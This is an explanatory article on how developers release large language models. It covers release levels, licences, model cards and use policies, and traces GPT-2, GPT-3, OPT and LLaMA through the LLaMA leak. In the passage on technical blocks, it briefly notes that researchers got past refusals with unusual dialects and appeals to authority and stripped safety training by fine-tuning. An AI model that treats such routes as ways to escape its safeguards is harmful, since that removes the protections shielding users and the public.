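# Release practice for large language models: research access, product deployment and use restrictions

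## What separates a research release from a deployed product

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using statistical patterns learned from a large body of writing. The organisation that trains one must decide who else may have it, in what form and for what purposes. Since 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, developers have offered some models to researchers for study and sold others as products, with written limits on the use of both. A limit might rule out commercial use, medical advice or any use outside a laboratory. How well it keeps a model out of unsuitable settings depends a good deal on how people obtained the model.

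### Weights, hosted models and downstream developers

Training a language model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns one piece of text into another. *GPT-NeoX-20B*, which the research collective EleutherAI published in 2022, has about 20.6 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model, train it further on new material (fine-tuning) and pass it on, all without telling the developer. A model whose weights the public can download is called an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that such a release is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies.

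The alternative is a hosted model, whose weights stay on the provider's servers. People use it through an app or write software that exchanges text with it through a programming interface (API). OpenAI took this route with GPT-3 in 2020 and describes that API as its "first product", on which other developers could build applications. A business that builds on someone else's model, whether through an API or from downloaded weights, is a downstream developer. The people who use its application may never learn whose model it uses.

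Releasing a model means making it available, in any form, to people outside the organisation that built it. Deploying it means using it in a product or service that people rely on, though definitions of deployment vary among companies and statutes. A laboratory can release a model that nobody deploys, or one that it would never deploy itself but that another company later builds into a product.

### Six levels of release

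*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) contains the best-known classification of release methods. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models, examined systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranged their release methods on a six-level scale.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement and some chosen samples | Gopher (DeepMind) |
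| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, with time in between to study harms | GPT-2 (OpenAI), four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A page or app for entering requests and reading results | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, while the developer withholds other components | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) |

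Further down the table, outsiders can examine more and the developer can control less. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) observes that people loosely use "open source" for both of the last two rows, as long as anyone may download the files without approval.

The line between a research release and a deployed product is not always clear. Staged release is a temporary phase, and GPT-2, which began that way, is now simply downloadable. Solaiman also treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can add to hosting, an API or a download. Gating works best on a hosted model, where the provider can withdraw access later. It is unreliable for downloads, because researchers who know each other share files. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but somebody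 leaked them after 12 days.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still uses Solaiman's levels as a starting point, along with Toby Shevlane's related idea of "structured access", in which a developer offers a model's abilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce policies, monitor use and revoke access. The 2026 proposal also sorts users by purpose (learning, exploration or frontier work), which Solaiman's levels leave out, and would have regulators run the tiers.

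### Available and accessible

Permission to download a model is little help to someone who cannot run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates availability, which is whether a developer has released a component, from access, which is whether a given person can use it. Access has three parts. Resourcing is the hardware and money that a model needs. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs and the skill needed to operate them. Utility is whether the model offers what the person wants, such as support for their language or for long documents.

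A comparison of four leading models of early 2025 shows how much hardware an open-weight model can require. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally in compressed form took at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors. At roughly $25,000 each, they cost $200,000, not including the servers to hold them. Running the model at its original precision, with inputs of the full permitted length, took twelve. GPT-4 was closed, so nobody outside the company could download it, but a person with a web browser could start using it within a minute. In a talk on the same work, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked how many people in the audience had used a language model through a text box and how many had hosted one themselves. Far fewer had hosted one.

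Cost is a poor substitute for a rule, however, because it keeps out university groups as well as fraudsters. It also stops being a barrier for small models. By 2025, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. Hosting gives the provider more control. Solaiman and colleagues note that a provider can monitor an API, cap the number of requests and block a user at any time, but can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine.

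### Reach and permission

The word "release" covers both how people get access to a model and what they may do with it. Solaiman's levels describe access, while the label "research release" describes permitted use and gives almost no indication of how many people have access.

On the model page for GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, EleutherAI states that it built the model mainly for research, that the model "is not a product" and that it is unfit for unsupervised conversation with people. Hugging Face nevertheless counted 878,866 downloads in one month in the summer of 2026, though this is not a count of users, since an automated system may download the same files repeatedly. EleutherAI warns against using the model as it stands, but permits anyone to fine-tune and adapt it for deployment under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence.

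A deployed product can be available to far fewer people than a research release. The German company Aleph Alpha, one of 30 developers surveyed in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), gave its weights only to customers, who ran them on their own premises. Microsoft's *HLS Model Catalog*, a range of models for health and life sciences, includes open models for research and prototyping that anybody can download. It also includes premium models for deployment, which Microsoft hosts itself and provides to firms under enterprise licences, with service guarantees and cover for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

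The provider of a deployed product promises paying customers that it will keep the service running, meet certain legal duties and stand by the intended use. With a research release, the developer states that it makes no such promises. These commitments seem to distinguish the two better than openness or audience does, but Solaiman and colleagues concede that the line between research and commercial access "can be blurry", because research access can grow into a product.

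### The three documents

Developers write their limits down in three places, and the same sentence has a different force in each.

Developers publish a model card alongside a model to describe its intended uses, limits and test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 while at Google, and Hugging Face later built the format into its site. Many cards have a heading for out-of-scope uses, which are those the developer did not build or test the model for. Klyman points out that cards "are not enforceable contracts" and that licences and terms of service generally do not refer to them.

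An acceptable use policy (AUP) is the developer's list of prohibited uses. Klyman found 127 distinct prohibitions across the 30 developers' policies, from harassment to plagiarism. A hosted model's AUP binds the account holder, who accepts it as part of the terms of service. An open-weight model's AUP binds a downloader if the developer has written it into the licence. An AUP that is only posted on a website is less clearly binding. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a policy needs the user's consent or something close to it, and that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it.

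A licence is the rights holder's permission to copy, run, alter and pass on the model. Developers seldom write their own. Most choose a standard licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which was written for ordinary software and doesn't restrict what the model is used for. Others choose a behavioural-use licence, which grants the usual freedoms but prohibits listed uses, or a licence that prohibits all commercial use. A licence is meant to bind everyone who relies on its permission, including downstream developers, but whether copyright protects weights at all is unsettled.

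Chae and colleagues checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found a model card for 498 of them, an explicit licence for 425 and an acceptable use policy for only 106. About 61% carried a permissive open-source licence, which does not restrict what a model is used for, so any such restriction on these models could appear only in the card or on a web page outside the licence.

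### Four ways a limit can work

A developer's statement that a model is "not for medical use" can affect how the model is used in four ways: it can inform users, bind them, be backed by a technical block, or be backed by monitoring.

A statement that a model is unsuitable for some use can *inform* careful readers, who then choose another model. This takes no enforcement, and it may account for much of the good that such statements do. Klyman argues that most users are not bad actors and may follow a policy that nobody enforces. Informing does not affect people who never read the statement or who disagree with it.

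A use restriction can be legally binding, so that a user who breaches it risks a lawsuit or the loss of a contract. Klyman expects this to work on companies, which are averse to legal risk, but to have little effect on the average individual. Klyman gives reasons for this prediction but does not measure compliance.

A developer can back a use policy with a technical *block*. OpenAI removed some prohibited material from GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. Other developers filter the model's answers or vet applicants before giving them access. A block works even on people who have never heard of the policy, but it fails in well-documented ways. Researchers have got past refusals with unusual dialects and appeals to authority, and have removed safety training by fine-tuning, even through a provider's own API. Users who download the weights can also switch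 off the filter.

Finally, the provider can *monitor* use and punish breaches by limiting an account's queries or closing it. Only a party that can see the traffic can do this, which in practice means whoever hosts the model. Honest customers also lose some privacy, because the provider or its software has to read what they type.

### A chatbot for patients

Suppose a small firm that sells booking software to clinics wants to add a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. Its engineers find an open-weight medical model trained by a university group. The model card lists research as the only intended use and clinical use as out of scope. The engineers like the model's answers and copy the weights to the firm's server.

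An engineer who reads the model card learns that the group tested the model on benchmark questions and never on patients, which could lead a conscientious firm to end the project. But an engineer who skips the card to meet a deadline can still use the model, and the group has no claim against the firm for ignoring the card.

An acceptable use policy might not mention medical advice, since only 8 of the 30 policies in Klyman's sample restrict it. If the group's policy does restrict it, and the licence incorporates the policy, the firm is in breach from the day the chatbot launches. If the group releases the model under an Apache 2.0 licence and posts the policy separately on its website, the firm can argue that it never agreed to the policy.

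A research-only licence is the strongest of the written barriers here. A hospital's procurement office or a prospective investor may well ask to see the licences for everything in the product, and the firm would have no good answer. But the group can only act on a breach it knows about, and patients see only a text box with the firm's logo, which doesn't show which model is behind it. A permissive licence removes even this barrier and allows the firm to do exactly what the model card advises against.

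Microsoft's *LLaVA-Med-v1.5-Mistral-7B* answers questions about medical images. Its model card puts "any deployed use case", commercial or not, out of scope and rules out clinical decisions. The card's licence line, however, points to the terms of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the general-purpose model underneath, which Microsoft says it chose "for a better commercial license". According to NVIDIA's *Mistral-7B-Instruct* page, those terms are Apache 2.0. In 2024 the code repository for Microsoft's *LLaVA-Med* carried a stricter notice that limited the licence to research and expressly banned clinical use, but it cited the terms of LLaMA, Vicuna and GPT-4, so it is doubtful that it applies to the Mistral version. Microsoft also lists the model, with the same research-only card, in the catalogue for its commercial cloud customers. Hugging Face counted 10,483 downloads in one month in early 2026,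 but it is unknown how many led to a deployed product.

The university group could have tried to block the firm by technical means. If it had gated the download, the firm would have had to state its purpose, and an honest application would have failed. But a dishonest one might have succeeded, and the firm could have avoided the gate by getting a copy from a former student. Training the model to refuse patients' questions would have helped little, because a medical model that refuses medical questions is useless for research and the firm could have fine-tuned the refusals away.

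The firm's decision to download the model matters most for monitoring, because the group cannot see what happens on the firm's server. If the firm had used a hosted model, the provider could have noticed many questions about doses and side effects coming from one account, asked what the account was for and closed it. Some patients would have received answers by then, and the firm could still have downloaded an open-weight model after losing its account.

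## 2019 to 2021: staged release of GPT-2 and reviewed access to GPT-3

In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 as files that anyone could copy, starting with a small version and ending with the full model. In June 2020, 16 months after the first GPT-2 release, it offered GPT-3 through an API and began to approve or reject each product that developers wanted to build on it. The company could decide only when people got GPT-2, but the API also let it decide who could use GPT-3 and for what, and change those decisions later.

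### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version, with 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights), could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

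OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and gave researchers a version about 8% of the size to experiment with. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but believed that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

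In February 2019 OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. In May it changed its position and planned to publish GPT-2 in instalments, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI called this approach "staged release" and also shared the larger versions privately with chosen partners.

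| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with partners and published sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on the first six months and a model-sharing agreement for others to reuse |
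| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published software for detecting the model's text |

Older accounts give the first two sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters because OpenAI initially miscounted. The date of the last release comes from the technology news site Synced (2019), which covered it the same day.

### What OpenAI and its partners learned between stages

By August 2019, OpenAI had four research groups studying the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full model. The University of Oregon tested GPT-2 for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned. The other two groups studied propaganda, which had worried OpenAI most.

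Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate a disinformation campaign, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's output. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

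In a later Cornell survey, however, people found the full GPT-2 model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version. They rated the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. OpenAI gave the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model, but it was comparing that model with one it had already released in August. When each version in a staged release is compared only with the one before it, the risk can grow in small steps until the developer publishes a model it would have refused to publish at the outset.

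Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), and the resulting models produced propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could do the same, though the researchers did not report any who had.

In August 2019, OpenAI estimated that a detector of machine-generated text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful in practice. The detector it published in November fell short of this, catching about 95% of the text generated by the full GPT-2 model, and OpenAI advised against relying on it alone.

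After nine months, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own computers and acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

### Replications and early products

By August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 model, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Several of the groups also limited what they released. Hugging Face declined to release its large version, and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington withheld the larger sizes of their news-writing model, Grover. These limits were voluntary, so any one group could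 make a comparable model public. By the end of August Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, had recreated GPT-2 as an open-source model. In October Google released T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, for public download.

OpenAI had the full-sized GPT-2 largely to itself for about six months. It continued the staged release for another two or three months, although withholding the model no longer kept much from anyone. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had continued to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

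Developers built products on GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. Adam King, an independent developer, built TalktoTransformer.com, a website where anybody could try the released versions. Another team used GPT-2 to build Deep TabNine, which completes programmers' code. OpenAI had offered the small model in February for researchers to experiment with, and by August it counted code completion among the benefits of the release.

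### The model card

The *GPT-2 model card* (2019) is dated August, with a revision in November, and follows the format that Mitchell and colleagues had just proposed. Hugging Face reproduces the main passages on *GPT-2 XL*, its download page for the full model. OpenAI names AI researchers and practitioners as the primary intended users and also expects secondary uses such as writing aids, fiction, games and chatbots.

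In the card, OpenAI says it does not support uses "that require the generated text to be true", because models like GPT-2 do not distinguish fact from fiction. It also recommends against deploying them in systems that interact with people unless the deployer first studies the biases relevant to that use, since the models reproduce the biases in their training data. OpenAI had found no significant difference in bias between the two largest versions, so it advised similar caution with all versions.

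A company could meet the card's second limit by doing the study. The first is much harder to meet, since it covers most question answering and all medical advice. Yet according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's August report listed question-answering systems for medical assistance among the beneficial applications that people were developing. Outside developers could hardly be expected to treat the card as a prohibition when OpenAI itself welcomed a use that the card did not support. The licence, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, did not require them to follow the card's advice either.

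### Arguments over staged release

The argument for staged release was that it allowed time for research. The partners measured how convincing the text was before the full model came out, and other researchers began working on detection. Peter Eckersley, then research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group to which OpenAI belonged, called it "a useful experiment" that had shown how many details a publication decision involves. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued that if AI researchers ever build something really dangerous, they will need past cases to learn from, and that somebody has to create the first ones.

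Some researchers dismissed the staged release of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also staged the release of Grover. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought that staging did little good for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent. The evidence from 2019 supports Huyen's first point. Staging also had some success as a precedent, because several laboratories adopted similar schedules that summer.

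Cohen objected that withholding GPT-2's weights slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because the best tools for detecting the model's text were models like GPT-2. OpenAI had partly addressed this: it had published hundreds of thousands of sample outputs in May and had given the University of Texas the full model. But OpenAI chose its partners itself, and anyone else who wanted to study the full model had to wait or build their own. In November, OpenAI came close to conceding Cohen's point when it said it was publishing the full model to help people detect its output.

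### Getting an application approved for GPT-3

OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API on 11 June 2020 as an invitation-only test. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights: sales would pay for research, most organisations could not afford to run such large models, and the company could respond to misuse. It contrasted this with GPT-2, saying that malicious use is hard to prevent once a developer has published a model, whereas an API lets the developer restrict access to approved customers and uses.

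OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that its staff first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research artefact and filtered toxic text out of its training data less aggressively than they might have for a production system. When GPT-3 became a product, OpenAI therefore had to rely on its customer rules for much of its safety.

Developers who wanted to build on GPT-3 had to request access and wait. OpenAI reviewed them before they could even experiment with the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). Academics could apply to a separate programme, which also drew tens of thousands of applicants and at first admitted very few. OpenAI gave priority to work on fairness and representation.

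Once developers had access, they could build a prototype and compare it with OpenAI's use-case guidelines, which sorted applications roughly by how much freedom they gave users. *Exploring GPT-3*, a 2021 developers' handbook, gives the example of an app that answers questions only from a file of prepared answers. The guidelines classed it as "almost-always approvable", although OpenAI still decided each case individually.

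OpenAI set numerical limits on riskier types of tool, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It sometimes approved summarising tools if they accepted no more than 150 tokens and filtered out unsafe content, according to a guideline a developer quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*. Tools that completed a user's sentence could add up to 30 tokens, according to another thread, *Content Completer requirements library*. OpenAI refused tools that wrote more than about two sentences on a topic of the user's choice. In February 2021 it clarified that it would not allow generators of tweets or Instagram posts either, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2025).

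OpenAI required chatbots to have a clear business purpose or some other definite value to users. According to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Safety guidance*, it occasionally approved chatbots for social conversation, but only if they weren't companions and the developer could reliably confine them to a few topics. A reply in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* quotes OpenAI's documentation on some of the reasons, including the risk that a chatbot might give the wrong answer to somebody asking whether they were having a medical emergency.

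Before launching a product built on GPT-3, the developer filled in a Pre-Launch Review Request. OpenAI asked for a description of the product in no more than five lines, the longest input and output it allowed, its likely users and the developer's precautions against misuse. It also asked for a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing what happened when someone typed something irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI usually replied within two working days, either approving the request, asking for more information or refusing. A firm building a chatbot for patients could have downloaded a medical model without telling anyone, but it would have had to go through this review to launch the chatbot on GPT-3.

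OpenAI limited how much text each approved application could generate and how quickly it could make requests. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, and OpenAI also required safeguards such as verifying users or having a person check the output. It offered a filter that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and set it to err towards caution, which meant more false alarms.

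### Refusal and revocation

Because OpenAI hosted GPT-3, it could refuse a use before the public encountered it and withdraw access from customers it had already approved, neither of which it could do with GPT-2. OpenAI said it would cut off applications that caused harm, such as harassment, deception or spam, and those with too few safeguards against misuse by their users. It could also tighten a rule and apply the change to everyone still using the API.

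The same powers created uncertainty for honest developers. One complained in the chatbot thread that OpenAI had changed its guidelines and no longer allowed the developer's half-built product. Others pointed out that established writing tools produced far more than 30 tokens at a time. One had given a random idea to a tool called ShortlyAI and got 147 tokens back. An OpenAI employee replied that some products had been approved before the current rules, that some companies were partners helping to develop the guidelines, and that some features ran on other companies' models. To newcomers, this looked like a privilege for earlier developers.

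OpenAI also learned much more about misuse than it had with GPT-2. By March 2022 it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. Many were doing things it had not expected, or had not expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. The contrast with GPT-2's clean record does not measure the change in misuse, because GPT-3 was more capable and had different users. Part of the contrast surely comes from OpenAI being able to look for misuse of GPT-3, and its count leaves out any actors it missed.

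OpenAI had limited the length of outputs because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles by hand. When it tested longer outputs, it found that the limits had little effect on policy violations, and it came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater danger. Developers had spent a good deal of effort designing around the limits, but OpenAI could test and relax them because it ran the service.

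On 18 November 2021 OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries, citing better safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Developers could now experiment immediately but still needed a review before going live. The company also published a list of nine kinds of prohibited content, including hate, self-harm, political campaigning and malware. From 25 October 2022 developers could launch without waiting for a response to their review request. On 9 November, three weeks before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and replaced the review with automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI had been able to check every product in advance when there were a few hundred, but stopped as the number of developers grew.

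### How long others waited for a GPT-3 of their own

OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020 for use in Microsoft's products but did not publish the weights. Everyone else who wanted to run a comparable model on their own machines had to wait for another organisation to train one. EleutherAI started writing code in December 2020 and published GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, with 20 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Meta's OPT-175B, which matched GPT-3 in size, followed in May 2022, two years after OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper.

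Most of those two years went into getting money and hardware and doing the engineering, and would have done so whatever OpenAI had said about its methods. The paper had disclosed the model's design and training settings, and EleutherAI copied many of the settings because it lacked the resources to search for its own. OpenAI had withheld the training code. If the code had been public, EleutherAI's mostly part-time contributors might have finished about two months sooner, and Meta's larger team about two weeks sooner. These are informed guesses, and for EleutherAI anything from one to six months is plausible. Assembling a training dataset probably took EleutherAI another month or so.

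Companies with enough money were hardly delayed. Google and DeepMind had built better models than GPT-3 before anyone could download an equivalent, and AI21 Labs in Israel and Inspur in China had trained their own large models and offered them through APIs, as OpenAI did. Universities, non-profits and small firms waited much longer. They could study much of GPT-3's behaviour by sending it queries, if OpenAI gave them access, but they could not examine its internal workings or fine-tune it without OpenAI's involvement. EleutherAI and Meta both cited wider access for researchers as a reason for publishing their models' weights.

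## 2022 to 2023: model weights released for research only

In May 2022 Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. It released LLaMA on nearly the same terms in February 2023. About a week later somebody put LLaMA's weights online for anyone to download. In July Meta allowed most companies to build products on the next version, Llama 2.

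### OPT-175B

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models that Meta built to perform about as well as GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters. People had to apply for the largest, and Meta accepted academics, people affiliated with government or civil-society organisations, and industrial research laboratories.

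The team considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment", and its tests supported this. When the team had OPT-175B continue each of 10,000 opening passages 25 times, the model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, it scored 69.5 against GPT-3's 67.2 (lower is better). The team knew of techniques for reducing toxicity and bias but chose not to apply them because it wanted to replicate GPT-3. It left that work to later users and relied on the licence to keep the model out of products in the meantime.

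The OPT-175B model card puts production use and "real-world deployments" out of scope. Unlike OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2, these limits are backed by the model's licence. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) permits only non-commercial research. It forbids commercial or production use, military and nuclear purposes, surveillance (including research on surveillance) and biometric processing. The prohibitions also cover anything made from the model and any text it generates. A breach ends the licence automatically, and Meta can end it at any time by giving notice.

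Meta later reported that it had given hundreds of universities, industry laboratories and other organisations access to OPT. Hardware limited use of the largest model, as did the application form and the licence, and many other organisations could not have run it even with approval. The newsletter article *GPT-Free* quotes Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI, who wanted to use OPT-175B but said that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure" to run it.

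Only the licence restricted use of the smaller OPT models, and Hugging Face initially listed the wrong one for the 30-billion-parameter version. In the forum thread *Facebook/opt-30b license*, a user pointed out that the site showed the permissive MIT licence, and staff corrected it. Until then, a company could have concluded in good faith from the listing that commercial use was allowed. Researchers still use these models under the original terms. *ConMeZO* (2025) tests a fine-tuning method on two of them and records their non-commercial licence in an appendix.

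### LLaMA's licence and model card

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta trained these smaller models on more text so that researchers without large computing clusters could run and adapt them. According to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA*, LLaMA beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests.

Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would decide on access case by case, for the same kinds of applicant as with OPT-175B. This time, applicants needed approval for every model size. Meta said the non-commercial licence was meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", a phrase it had also used when announcing OPT. The *LLaMA License Agreement* repeats OPT's prohibitions almost word for word and adds a longer passage on export controls and sanctions.

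Meta's *LLaMA Model Card* names researchers as the intended users. It warns against building applications on LLaMA before reassessing and reducing the risks. Meta had not trained LLaMA with human feedback, the usual way of teaching a model to be helpful and avoid offensive answers, so it warned that the model could produce toxic or false text. The card also rules out using LLaMA to inform decisions "about matters central to human life", which would presumably exclude a chatbot that advises patients.

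The card and the licence set different limits. An engineer who read only the card could conclude that an application was acceptable after a risk evaluation, though Meta didn't specify who should carry it out or what result would suffice. The licence prohibited commercial and production use regardless of any evaluation. Meta reused the card's application warning for its music generator, MusicGen-Large (Stanford CRFM, 2024).

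### The leak

About a week after the announcement, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent that let people download LLaMA from one another's computers. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that the leaked files matched Meta's originals.

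Nellis reported for Reuters, in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*, that Meta said it would continue to release models to approved researchers. Meta did not deny the leak and acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

Meanwhile, Meta began asking websites to remove copies. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, alleging that a repository called llama-dl hosted LLaMA or helped people download it (Meta, 2023). Other users had made hundreds of copies of the repository. The firm had reviewed a sample and believed that most of them infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403.

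In the notice, Meta's agents wrote that nobody could distribute LLaMA without Meta's written permission, but the licence allowed approved researchers to distribute copies for their own non-commercial research if they included the licence text. A public torrent hardly fits that description, but a researcher who shared the files with a colleague might have been able to argue that the licence allowed it.

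The takedowns could not remove the torrent, because no single website controlled it. LLaMA also required much less equipment than OPT-175B. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100 processor, and that the programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook Pro. A copy of the smallest version later appeared on Hugging Face with an unenforced note asking people to use it only if Meta had already approved them and they had either lost their own copy or had trouble converting it.

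### Alpaca and Vicuna

In March 2023 a group at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. The group had authorised access to LLaMA, according to VentureBeat, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak. The Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* puts the code and data under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The group could not release the model under that licence because Meta's ban on commercial and production use extends to derivative works.

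Stanford therefore limited Alpaca to academic research. It gave two further reasons: it had generated the training examples with an OpenAI model, whose terms forbid using its output to develop competing models, and it had not built adequate safety measures.

The group also opened a demo where anyone could ask Alpaca questions, but soon closed it. Two US senators later attributed the closure to incorrect information and troubling responses, citing a Gizmodo article whose headline also mentions rising costs. The code and data stayed public, so anyone with a copy of LLaMA could still train a similar model.

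Researchers from Berkeley and several other universities released Vicuna at the end of March. They had fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, and they also restricted the result to non-commercial use. To comply with Meta's licence, they published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, so users needed LLaMA's weights to reconstruct Vicuna. Meta required people to apply for those weights, but they had already leaked, and people could download them by torrent instead.

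Other developers avoided the restriction by starting from a different model. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists a LLaMA version of the volunteer-built chatbot OpenAssistant under a non-commercial licence. It also mentions a version based on Pythia, an open model from EleutherAI. This version has an Apache licence, so businesses could use it without asking Meta.

### The senators' letter

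On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked what risk assessments Meta had made, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and what it had done to prevent a leak or track misuse. They also asked whether Meta had considered an API or its own restricted environment instead of distributing the weights.

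The senators accepted that open models help research and competition, but complained that Meta had added few protections to LLaMA itself. ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA complied. This is roughly what the model card suggests for a model not trained on human preferences. It also shows how much Meta had relied on controlling access.

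VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach to ..." at a staff meeting. A week after the letter, VentureBeat covered reports that Meta was preparing a version for commercial use.

Several experts defended the release. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, said that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the leading companies' largest models and did not pose "an unacceptable risk". Vipul Ved Prakash, who had worked on anti-spam systems, argued that spammers had cheaper tools. Prakash also had a stake in the matter as head of Together, a company recreating LLaMA's training data for open models.

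### What researchers do with weights

Hosted access through an API, which the senators asked about, would have made a leak much less likely. It would also have limited research considerably, judging by a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) searched for papers that mentioned any of eight families of open-weight models in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family and identified 258, published between 2019 and 2024, that used a model in a way that required its weights.

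| Use | What researchers did | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapted a model to a task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Studied its weights and internal processes | 27% |
| Compression | Made it smaller or cheaper to run | 27% |
| Modification | Altered it in ways not covered by the other categories | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Trained it further on large, general collections of text | 8% |
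| Combination | Merged models, or linked text with images | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Tested it on different computing equipment | 1% |

Some papers appear in more than one row. The researchers left out papers that only prompted a model and studied its replies, so the percentages cover only the research on open models that needs weights.

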